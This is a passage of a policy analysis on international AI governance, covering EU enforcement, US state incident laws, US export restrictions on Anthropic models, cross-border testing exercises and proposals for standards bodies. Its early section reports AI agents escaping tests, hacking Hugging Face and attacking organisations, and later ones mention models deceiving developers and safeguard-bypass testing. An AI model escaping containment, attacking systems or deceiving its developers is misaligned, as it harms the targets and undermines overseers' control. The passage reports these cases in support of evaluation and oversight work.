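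The questions seem to have made the Code a benchmark even for companies that didn't sign it. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expected each provider either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way.

By then the office had a difficult case. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic later disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said on 11 September that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission questioned both companies in October. Uuk describes further questions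 in November about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests for information. It has not yet fined a developer or withdrawn a model under these rules.

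*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, and the agents escaped from tests rather than from products on sale. But people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the companies successfully argue that the exemption applies, a developer could avoid European rules by keeping its strongest model in-house, during the period when it knows least about what the model will do.

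Politics may also slow enforcement. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that wants the rules enforced, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years, and four of those months have now passed.

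#### Do companies apply the Code outside Europe?

Several signatories follow much of the Code worldwide, but that does not show that the EU caused them to do so. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published company-wide safety frameworks before the Code existed, and many developers promised such frameworks in Seoul in 2024. The Code's drafters took a good deal from this practice, so influence ran in both directions between the EU and the Californian companies.

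Better evidence would be a practice that companies adopted only after the Code and also applied to models they did not sell in Europe. For example, a developer might prepare a full European-style risk report for a model available only to American customers. Such evidence is hard to find because companies send the reports to the AI Office and publish summaries only where these help to assess or reduce the risk. So far, the Code has probably made it harder for its signatories to abandon existing practices. This effect is useful, but weaker than the one Bradford's theory describes.

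### California and New York

Two American states have also written rules for frontier developers. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework and report certain incidents.

| | EU Code, safety chapter | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the fullest duties | Providers of the most advanced models, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with annual revenue above $500 million | Similar to California |
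| Incidents to report | Physical harm, serious cyber breaches, stolen weights, violations of fundamental rights | Mainly events that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, plus some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Largely California's definition |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

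The definitions of a reportable incident differ more than the reporting deadlines. Suppose an AI agent breaks into another company's servers and copies customer records, but nobody is hurt. Under the Code, a signatory should report a serious cyber breach within five days. Under SB 53, the developer probably doesn't have to report the break-in unless the model deceived it in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. Even the theft of model weights is reportable in California only if it leads to death or injury. New York's legislature first passed a broader definition, which could have covered a model acting without a user's request, but then moved towards California's text.

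A company could combine these rules into one internal procedure, using Europe's wider definition and, for most incidents, New York's 72-hour deadline. This would create a common standard that no government had written. The company could also keep three separate forms at little cost, but it would still need only one system to detect incidents, and that system would have to catch everything the broadest definition covers.

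California's emergency services office can also accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict as its own. Such a rule may eventually exist, since Trump's AI task force said in October 2026 that developers must report security incidents, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Neither state accepts a report to Brussels in place of its own. But California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they take national and international standards into account. This gives the texts of SC 42, the international AI standards committee, some influence in California without making any of them compulsory.

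### When the developers' home government controls access

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to it and to the more powerful Mythos 5. According to ChinaTalk, the department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department did not have to publish a general rule first.

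The restriction covered everyone outside the United States and foreign nationals inside it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that this included its own foreign employees and that the company had to disable both models for all customers to ensure compliance. According to Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*, Anthropic had no technical means of excluding only foreigners, so even the National Security Agency lost access. This non-divisibility, which is supposed to help the EU, turned an American restriction on foreigners into a worldwide shutdown.

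The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said another company claimed to have bypassed a model's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release. The other company was Amazon, according to an Anthropic statement published by MLex (2026). Anthropic replied that the method revealed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

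The department lifted the restriction after 18 days. Officials had already let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 from 26 June, but foreign partners had to wait longer. Fable 5 returned to the public worldwide on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer.

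#### How allied governments reacted

Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that European officials were especially frustrated because Anthropic, after weeks of negotiation, had offered the EU access to Mythos only days before the order. The Commission said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, described the episode as a wake-up call.

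European researchers agreed that dependence was a problem but disagreed on the remedy. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin told the Science Media Center that Europe had to develop and run its own models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought that Europe could not compete with Mythos or Fable and should secure access through contracts, data-centre investment and credible trade threats. Röttger's plan is quicker, but a contract with Anthropic would not have prevented the June shutdown, because the company was obeying an order from its own government. Preventing it would have required a commitment from Washington.

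The order also hurt American exports. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, told Axios that the order showed the strategy behind the government's AI export programme no longer mattered to decision-makers (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, Kerry (2026) compares the order to Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance, which set off a lasting search for alternatives to American technology. Kerry was acting commerce secretary when that story broke. He counts about 135 government-funded projects in 46 countries to build AI under national control, though many began before the order.

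#### How early access could become a standard

Suppose a developer gives American officials a model before release, and they find that it helps too readily with one kind of cyberattack. The developer then trains it to refuse those requests. Buyers in Brazil, Japan and Kenya get a model with the same refusals, although their governments had no part in choosing the test and cannot read the test itself. If the officials never checked whether the model gives dangerous medical advice in Portuguese, the Brazilian government cannot assume that anyone else did.

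This arrangement would give every importing country the same minimum level of safety, but the United States would choose which risks it addressed. The test is secret, so it would not be a shared specification. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say which models took part. The June order does not directly mention testing. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order gives no purpose for the 30 days of access beyond identifying which models it covers, and that its link to CAISI's evaluations is unclear.

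Importing governments could test the models themselves, but the United States can delay that too, even for Britain, which has one of the best government testing teams in the world. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release but did not receive Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October The Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped the request.

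The United States might also export different versions of its AI models to different countries. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) argues that the June order points towards such a system. Washington could then offer the strongest version to governments that accept its security rules, perhaps through Pax Silica, its supply-chain alliance. A government could no longer learn much from another country's test results about the version its own citizens use.

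A government that controls access to AI models can also prevent another from using its market power. The EU can set conditions for models sold in Europe, but it had nothing to regulate in June once Washington had made Anthropic withdraw them. The American power to block access is harder to use often, however, because each interruption gives foreign customers another reason to look for a supplier that Washington cannot cut off.

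### Open-weight models limit both kinds of power

Such suppliers already exist. Chinese companies release many of their models as open weights, so buyers can run them on their own computers. CEPA argued during the June episode that many Chinese systems had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, would probably match its capabilities within months and were entirely outside American export controls. Politis reports that a new model from China's Zhipu AI could already match the latest American ones at one security task.

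Some American companies use Chinese models too, including Airbnb and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Buyers with access to the best American models therefore sometimes prefer Chinese ones, though two companies are too few to show how common this is.

The United States could restrict who uses these models within its borders, but it cannot control a Chinese developer's release, just as the EU could not control Anthropic's in June.

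European law has a similar gap. The AI Act applies to a Chinese developer that puts a model on the European market, and the exemption for open-source models does not cover the most advanced ones. The Commission could order a hosting site to remove a model, but it could not retrieve the copies companies had already downloaded. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that adapts a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training, and most business users will use far less.

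Safety rules alone probably do not drive many buyers to open models. If a developer with $10 billion in annual sales spent $50 million on extra testing, it could recover the cost by raising prices 0.5%. Few customers would switch over that. Suddenly losing a service for 18 days is a much stronger reason to switch, so an unpredictable access policy may weaken American safety standards abroad more than strict testing would.

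Regulators also keep some influence over open models. Large models need expensive chips, and many companies rent those chips from cloud providers that a government can regulate. The best Chinese open models are still some months behind the best American models, so safeguards on the strongest models give companies some time to fix weaknesses in their software before anyone can use an open model to exploit them.

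## Comparable tests, mutual recognition and proposals for a new standards body

Most governments can neither set terms for a huge market nor decide who gets the strongest models, so they have to rely partly on tests that other countries run. If a model passes a test in London, a regulator in Nairobi still needs to know whether that result counts under Kenyan rules. The two governments can agree on this without passing the same law.

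### Four alternatives to identical rules

Governments with different AI laws can save developers and each other some work through any of four arrangements, listed here from the one that needs least trust to the one that needs most:

- A *matching table*, or crosswalk, sets two frameworks side by side and marks which requirements correspond. NIST and Singapore published one in 2023 for the US AI Risk Management Framework and Singapore's AI Verify.
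- A *common reporting format* gives every developer the same form, whatever rules it has to follow.
- *Interoperable test evidence* is a set of results that two regulators can each use under their own rules.
- *Mutual recognition* means that one government accepts another's test or certificate as meeting its own rules.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) uses "interoperability" more broadly, to mean any intentional overlap between rules, such as two governments writing the same standard into law. The narrower meaning is more useful here because it allows the laws to remain different.

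#### One biological test in two countries

Suppose a developer wants to sell a model in countries A and B, which both require a test of whether it helps people make biological weapons. Country A tests for the most the model could do, so its laboratory switches off the safeguards and allows ten attempts at each of 200 tasks. The government bars any model that completes more than 40% of them. Country B tests for what an ordinary user would get, so its laboratory leaves the safeguards on and allows one attempt at each task. Its limit is 5%.

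The model completes 70 tasks (35%) under A's conditions and 14 (7%) under B's, so it passes in A and fails in B.

Suppose also that each separate test costs $300,000 and each report to a regulator $40,000. A combined test that covers both sets of conditions costs $350,000, because most of the money pays for experts and preparation.

| Arrangement | What the developer pays for | Cost | What remains undecided |
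|---|---|---|---|
| None | Two tests, two reports | $680,000 | Everything |
| Matching table | Two tests, two reports, less legal research | Slightly under $680,000 | Whether requirements that look alike really are alike |
| Common reporting format | Two tests, one report | $640,000 | What each result means for the other country |
| Interoperable evidence | One combined test, two reports | $430,000 | Whether the model is safe enough, which each government judges for itself |
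| Mutual recognition of A's pass | One test, one report | $340,000 | Whether A's rule protects people in B well enough |

The matching table could mislead a careless reader because it would mark "test for biological misuse" as a match, even though the model passes one test and fails the other. A common format would show each score next to the conditions that produced it, so readers would not conclude that A's laboratory had found a more dangerous model.

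Interoperable evidence cuts the cost by more than a third and leaves each government to make its own decision, so Country A still admits the model and Country B still bars it. Mutual recognition halves the cost, but B has to admit a model that would have failed B's own test.

A weaker form of recognition avoids this by letting B keep its own limit while A's laboratory does the testing. The United States and the EU agreed in 1998 to let laboratories on one side test products such as telecommunications equipment against the other side's rules. This arrangement suits governments that trust each other's engineers but want to keep their own limits. No government is publicly known to accept another's pass on a frontier model in place of its own.

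### What laboratories learned by testing together

All of these except the matching table depend on knowing what a foreign test result means. The main evidence on that comes from NAAIMES, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

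The network's members confirmed a new name and mandate in San Diego in December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. In UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network describes its new focus as the science that underpins evaluation. It dropped "safety" from its name six months after the American institute did. The narrower purpose suits members that disagree about regulation, since they can all want two laboratories to get the same score without agreeing on what score is too high.

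The network has published three joint exercises.

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two for fraud and data leaks, two for hacking, all anonymous |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension, general questions | Requests involving crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, hacking |
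| Languages | 14, in one of the three tests | 10 | 9, for fraud and leaks |
| Who ran the models | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, with Australia and Japan repeating one language each | Singapore, United Kingdom, EU, Australia, France, South Korea |

#### The pilot

Three laboratories gave the same model the same school mathematics problems and got different scores. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reports 96.4% for the American laboratory, 94.8% for the British and 89.9% for the Singaporean, although the Americans and Singaporeans had used the same worked examples in their prompts. The teams shared their code and logs and traced the differences to how their software extracted answers and how much they let the model write. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

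The reading test produced a wider gap, which nobody could correct because it came from a choice about how to instruct the model. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent time improving its instructions, while the other two teams gave only basic ones. The model scored 82.7 in the United States, 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in the United Kingdom. If a regulator had set a limit of 80, the model would have exceeded it in one laboratory and stayed below it in the other two. The American team had measured what the model could do with help, as country A does in the biological example.

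#### Ten languages

For the language exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the two models answered acceptably 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English, and weakest against attempts to bypass them. However, both models protected privacy less well in English than in some other languages.

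The laboratories used another AI model to grade the answers and then had people check its grades. The model and the human reviewers disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. The model often accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information.

Differences in national law also affected the test. One copyright prompt concerned the poet T. S. Eliot, whose work has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. The Canadian team, which judged answers by Canadian law, pointed out that a request meant to be illegal was legal there. The same prompts can therefore measure slightly different things in two countries, even if the engineers do everything identically.

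#### Agents

The agents did much worse than the chatbots had. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports a pass rate of about 40% in English on roughly 1,500 tasks covering fraud and leaks. The highest pass rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. The tasks and models differed from those in the earlier exercise, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Grading was also less reliable. The two automatic graders disagreed with people about 23% and 28% of the time, and in most languages they were too lenient. If all of the better grader's errors were too lenient, a true pass rate of 40% would appear as 63%.

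In the hacking tests, the British, EU and Australian teams varied one setting at a time and found that the choice of test mattered more than any setting. Doubling the amount of text an agent could use added almost no successes, and removing a single tool made little difference. The agents ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may understate what they could do.

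*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model labelled E did worse when its answers were made more random, and that model F did not. UK AISI's summary of the same exercise reports the opposite, so someone has probably swapped the labels. A regulator who relied on the summary alone would have drawn the wrong conclusion about one of the two models.

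#### How comparable are the results?

Laboratories can get comparable results if they exchange much more than scores. They can remove software differences by sharing code, and either agree on the test conditions beforehand or report them. Judgements about what counts as harmful are harder to align because they depend on language, law and the person grading.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first guidance document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, makes a similar distinction. Evaluators should always score answers in the same way, but they may vary the prompts to find the best a model can do. It also notes that the EU's Code of Practice requires evaluations to be reproducible and valid both within the test and outside it. A European developer might therefore be unable to use a sound score from an American laboratory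 that kept poor records.

This experience is of limited help for the biological test. None of the three exercises covered biological weapons or tested a frontier model before release. The guidance does not cover agents, attempts to break safeguards, or studies of whether AI gives people more help than an internet search would. It also does not explain how to interpret results, which is what countries A and B disagree about.

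The joint work may have slowed too. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no published exercise after the one on agents. The United States did not take part in that exercise, although the hacking tests used software from CAISI. The country was still a member of the network when the guidance came out in July 2026.

### A common form for companies

The G7's Hiroshima framework is a common reporting format already in use across borders. The first questionnaire, from February 2025, covered subjects such as how a company identifies risks, protects its systems and marks AI-generated content, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. By 4 May 2026, 25 organisations had published reports, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*.

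The OECD launched a simpler version in Paris on 28 May. It has separate questions for companies that develop models, build applications or only use AI, and covers agents. OECD (2026) lists more than 50 organisations that had promised to complete it, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, the Paris transport operator RATP and a school. By October, 31 organisations had reported, so at least 20 of those listed had not.

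Anthropic was not on the May list, although it was among the 13 companies that had committed to the first version, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. It may report later, but the new version seems better designed to attract small businesses than to produce detailed evidence about the strongest models. For example, a school's report on how it uses AI may be useful to other schools, but it does not cover biological misuse.

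The form also has no legal standing elsewhere. The OECD warns that taking part does not amount to compliance with other frameworks or equivalence to them. The developer in the biological example could describe its testing in a Hiroshima report but would still owe reports to both countries.

Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws*, call for a stricter format in which a machine-readable file accompanies each model. They compare it to the component lists that software suppliers began to provide after the US government required them for its purchases. Each country would keep its own limits. The file would initially cover bias, energy use and the origin of training data, so it would need more fields to hold a dangerous-capability score. The repository planned in the Paris Call would hold test results, if the Call's signatories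 agree on a format.

### Proposals for a dedicated body

Forms and guidance leave open who decides what a good test is. In 2026 several people proposed a new organisation for that job.

#### The offer at Évian

The heads of the leading AI companies joined the G7 leaders for lunch at Évian on 17 June. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the world needed "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged governments to "resist the temptation to splinter". Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) treats these remarks as a joint offer from the companies to share oversight with governments.

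The companies may not have agreed on the details. Hassabis wanted American leadership, while Amodei backed a "global standards body" over the summer, according to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the leaders not to hand their responsibilities to laboratories like his.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argued in the Brookings article that the G7 should accept the proposal only if government and civil society take part and the results are enforceable. He thought the companies mainly wanted to avoid conflicting national rules, and that a body limited to technical questions would give "the appearance of accountability but without substance".

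Wheeler's standards would cover companies' conduct more than safety testing. His examples include giving application developers fair access to models and computing power, and auditing whether companies provide it. Such standards would address the power of a few large firms, but a company could treat every customer fairly and still release a model that helped with biological weapons.

He also goes too far in calling a voluntary standard only a suggestion. Companies follow many voluntary standards because customers, insurers or courts expect them to. His point is stronger for frontier models, where a developer that skips a test may gain months on its rivals and few customers can tell that it did.

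#### Certifying countries

Robert Trager (2026), who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, published a more detailed plan in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December. His body would assess governments and leave companies to their national regulators. It would work like this:

1. Governments create the body through a summit or ministerial declaration, which Trager thinks could take months, whereas a treaty has little chance at present.
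2. Members adopt common standards. These might ban models that pose serious biological risks, require outside evaluation, and allow AI to develop its successors only under strict supervision.
3. Each member writes the standards into its own rules.
4. The body certifies countries whose rules meet the standards and publicly lists those that fail.
5. Members trade AI technology only with certified countries.

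In the last step, members could penalize a listed country by refusing AI products whose supply chains pass through it and refusing to sell it chips, cloud services or the best models. Trager notes that the Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, South Korea makes memory, and Japan and Taiwan supply materials. This penalty would change states' incentives to cooperate, since a government that refused to test could no longer count on gaining from the refusal.

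The idea predates the current alarm about AI agents. *International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 paper by Trager and 11 co-authors, proposed an International AI Organization that would also have certified jurisdictions rather than companies. Jurisdictions that failed would have faced import bans and export controls.

### How aviation and finance treat countries that fail

Trager's plan borrows from two bodies that assess governments: the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering.

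Aviation adopted mutual recognition before it had international audits. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, a country must accept another's certificates for aircraft and pilots if these meet ICAO's minimum standards. This requirement is worth little if nobody checks that the standards are met, so ICAO has audited national authorities since 1999. Its auditors check whether a government has adequate aviation laws, licenses pilots properly, inspects its airlines and investigates accidents, but they don't certify the airlines themselves.

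ICAO publishes serious concerns and leaves other governments to decide what to do, because it cannot ground aircraft itself. After an audit in 2015 found weaknesses in Thailand's oversight, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. The United States did the same later that year and lifted its restriction only in 2025. These restrictions applied to well-run Thai airlines as well as bad ones, which gave the well-run airlines a reason to press their government for better inspectors.

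FATF began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a G7 summit declaration. Experts from other countries review each member's laws and visit to see whether they work. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a grey list while they carry out reforms, and the worst go on a black list. Trager explains that many banks stop dealing with blacklisted countries because they fear huge fines and losing access to dollars. FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow its standards.

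Wheeler cites FATF too, along with the Basel Committee, which writes capital rules that national regulators apply to banks. He dates the committee to the aftermath of the 2008 crisis, when it agreed new rules, but central bankers founded it in 1974.

#### What carries over to AI

Aviation appeals to people who find nuclear weapons a poor model for AI. Regroup Playbook points out that governments tightly restricted access to nuclear technology from the start, while AI, like flying, is part of daily life. The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety* reports that Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, thought AI might eventually need a regime like aviation's. Hassan Shahidi of the Flight Safety Foundation thought AI could also learn from aviation's accident investigations, which look for causes without assigning blame.

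The comparison with aviation is weaker on measurement. Aviation inspectors broadly agree on how to tell whether an aircraft is fit to fly. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the exact setting of the test. An auditor could confirm that a government requires biological testing and still not know whether the tests detect much.

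Trager thinks compliance would be easy to check because laws and executive orders are public. That is true of a duty to report incidents, but not of the American testing framework, which is confidential, or of voluntary company commitments. FATF had a related problem. Good laws on paper did not guarantee much, so it came to judge how well countries' systems worked in practice.

Enforcement would also depend on how powerful the listed country was. Banks fear FATF's lists largely because of the dollar, so the United States was always well placed to support the system, but an AI body might have to list the United States itself. The Netherlands would struggle to withhold chip-printing machines, since these contain American parts that Washington can control. Trager's penalties would probably work best against middle-sized countries that tried to attract developers with weak rules. That would still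 be useful if the larger powers did regulate, because it would keep companies from avoiding their rules by moving to these countries.

### Who would control the tests

The most obvious worry about the Évian offer is industry capture, since the companies would help write the tests they had to pass. NPR found that outside evaluators already face conflicts of interest and an unequal relationship with the companies they assess. Large companies can also use strict standards against smaller rivals. A $5 million test would cost 0.05% of annual sales for a developer with sales of $10 billion, but half of annual sales for one with $10 million.

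Keeping companies out would probably make the tests worse, because their engineers know the systems best. Wheeler would balance companies with officials and civil society, but those participants need money and technical staff to participate effectively. In Trager's plan, governments are the members and companies supply information. Developers could still lobby individual governments, but they would have to persuade several of them to weaken a standard.

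#### China

Hassabis's proposed body of democracies would exclude China, as NAAIMES does. A group without China would do little about a dangerous Chinese model that anyone could download, and a trade ban wouldn't stop people from downloading it.

Trager wants both the United States and China to take part and expects them to join if enough of their trading partners do. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) offers some support for starting with a small group, since China joined it in 2007, but that was 18 years after it was founded. China also now has its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and a certification scheme designed in Washington could push WAICO's members closer together.

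Sharing test methods with more countries is easier than admitting them as members. A Chinese laboratory can follow NAAIMES's published guidance without anyone's permission. If it and a British laboratory tested the same open-weight model and published their settings, each would learn something about the other's results without either government having to recognise the other's tests.

#### Countries without laboratories

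A country can take part in a joint test without controlling it. Adan and colleagues, who include Trager, examined what each NAAIMES member did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing results. Kenya graded answers in Kiswahili in one exercise and wrote ten fraud tasks for the next, but the published records contain no case of it running a model.

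Poverty doesn't fully explain this, because Canada's record is similar. The documents also don't show whether either country wanted a larger role, or whether the division of work made the results worse. But automatic graders for the agent tests were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best able to notice the mistakes had the least control over the graders.

Mutual recognition looks attractive to a country in Kenya's position because it could accept British results and avoid paying for its own laboratory. But it would also miss whatever the British tests missed, such as fraud through local payment services. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of a joint test, with several years of funding. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a related proposal by Gordon LaForge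 and Robert Orr for middle powers to share testing facilities and make access to their combined markets depend on safety tests.

### Keeping tests secret and up to date

A good test of biological misuse has to stay partly secret, both from attackers and from developers who might train a model on it. Scale AI has withheld the 600 questions in the chemistry test it built with CAISI so that no model can have seen them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. But foreign governments can't check questions they haven't seen, and they have more reason to want to check them because CAISI has a duty to oppose foreign rules.

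UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a suggestion from Canada's AI safety institute to disclose a test's purpose and method while withholding sensitive questions. Governments could also borrow a method from measurement laboratories in other fields, which have everyone measure the same sample. Suppose the American and British laboratories each ran their own secret biological test on the same five open-weight models, without revealing any questions to each other. If both ranked the models in the same order, each would have better grounds for relying on the other's result for a sixth model. If the rankings differed, they would know to investigate before either used the other's results.

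Tests and their settings can also become outdated as models improve. The pilot's organisers accepted in 2024 that their mathematics test was probably too easy to separate good models from better ones. Raising the limit on text did not help the agents of 2025, but UK AISI warns that more capable agents might use the extra text, so keeping the old limit could understate what they can do.

A formal standard can take three years to produce, so one that listed particular questions would often be out of date by the time it was published. It would last longer if it set out how laboratories must choose, run and report a test, and left the questions to a smaller group that could replace them every few months. FATF changes its rules quickly when it has to. Trager points out that it adopted new ones on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of September 2001. Replacing the questions creates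 a further problem for countries A and B, because a model that completed 35% of the old tasks might complete only 20% of a harder set without being any safer. Laboratories would have to run some older models on both sets before either government could tell whether its limit still meant the same thing.
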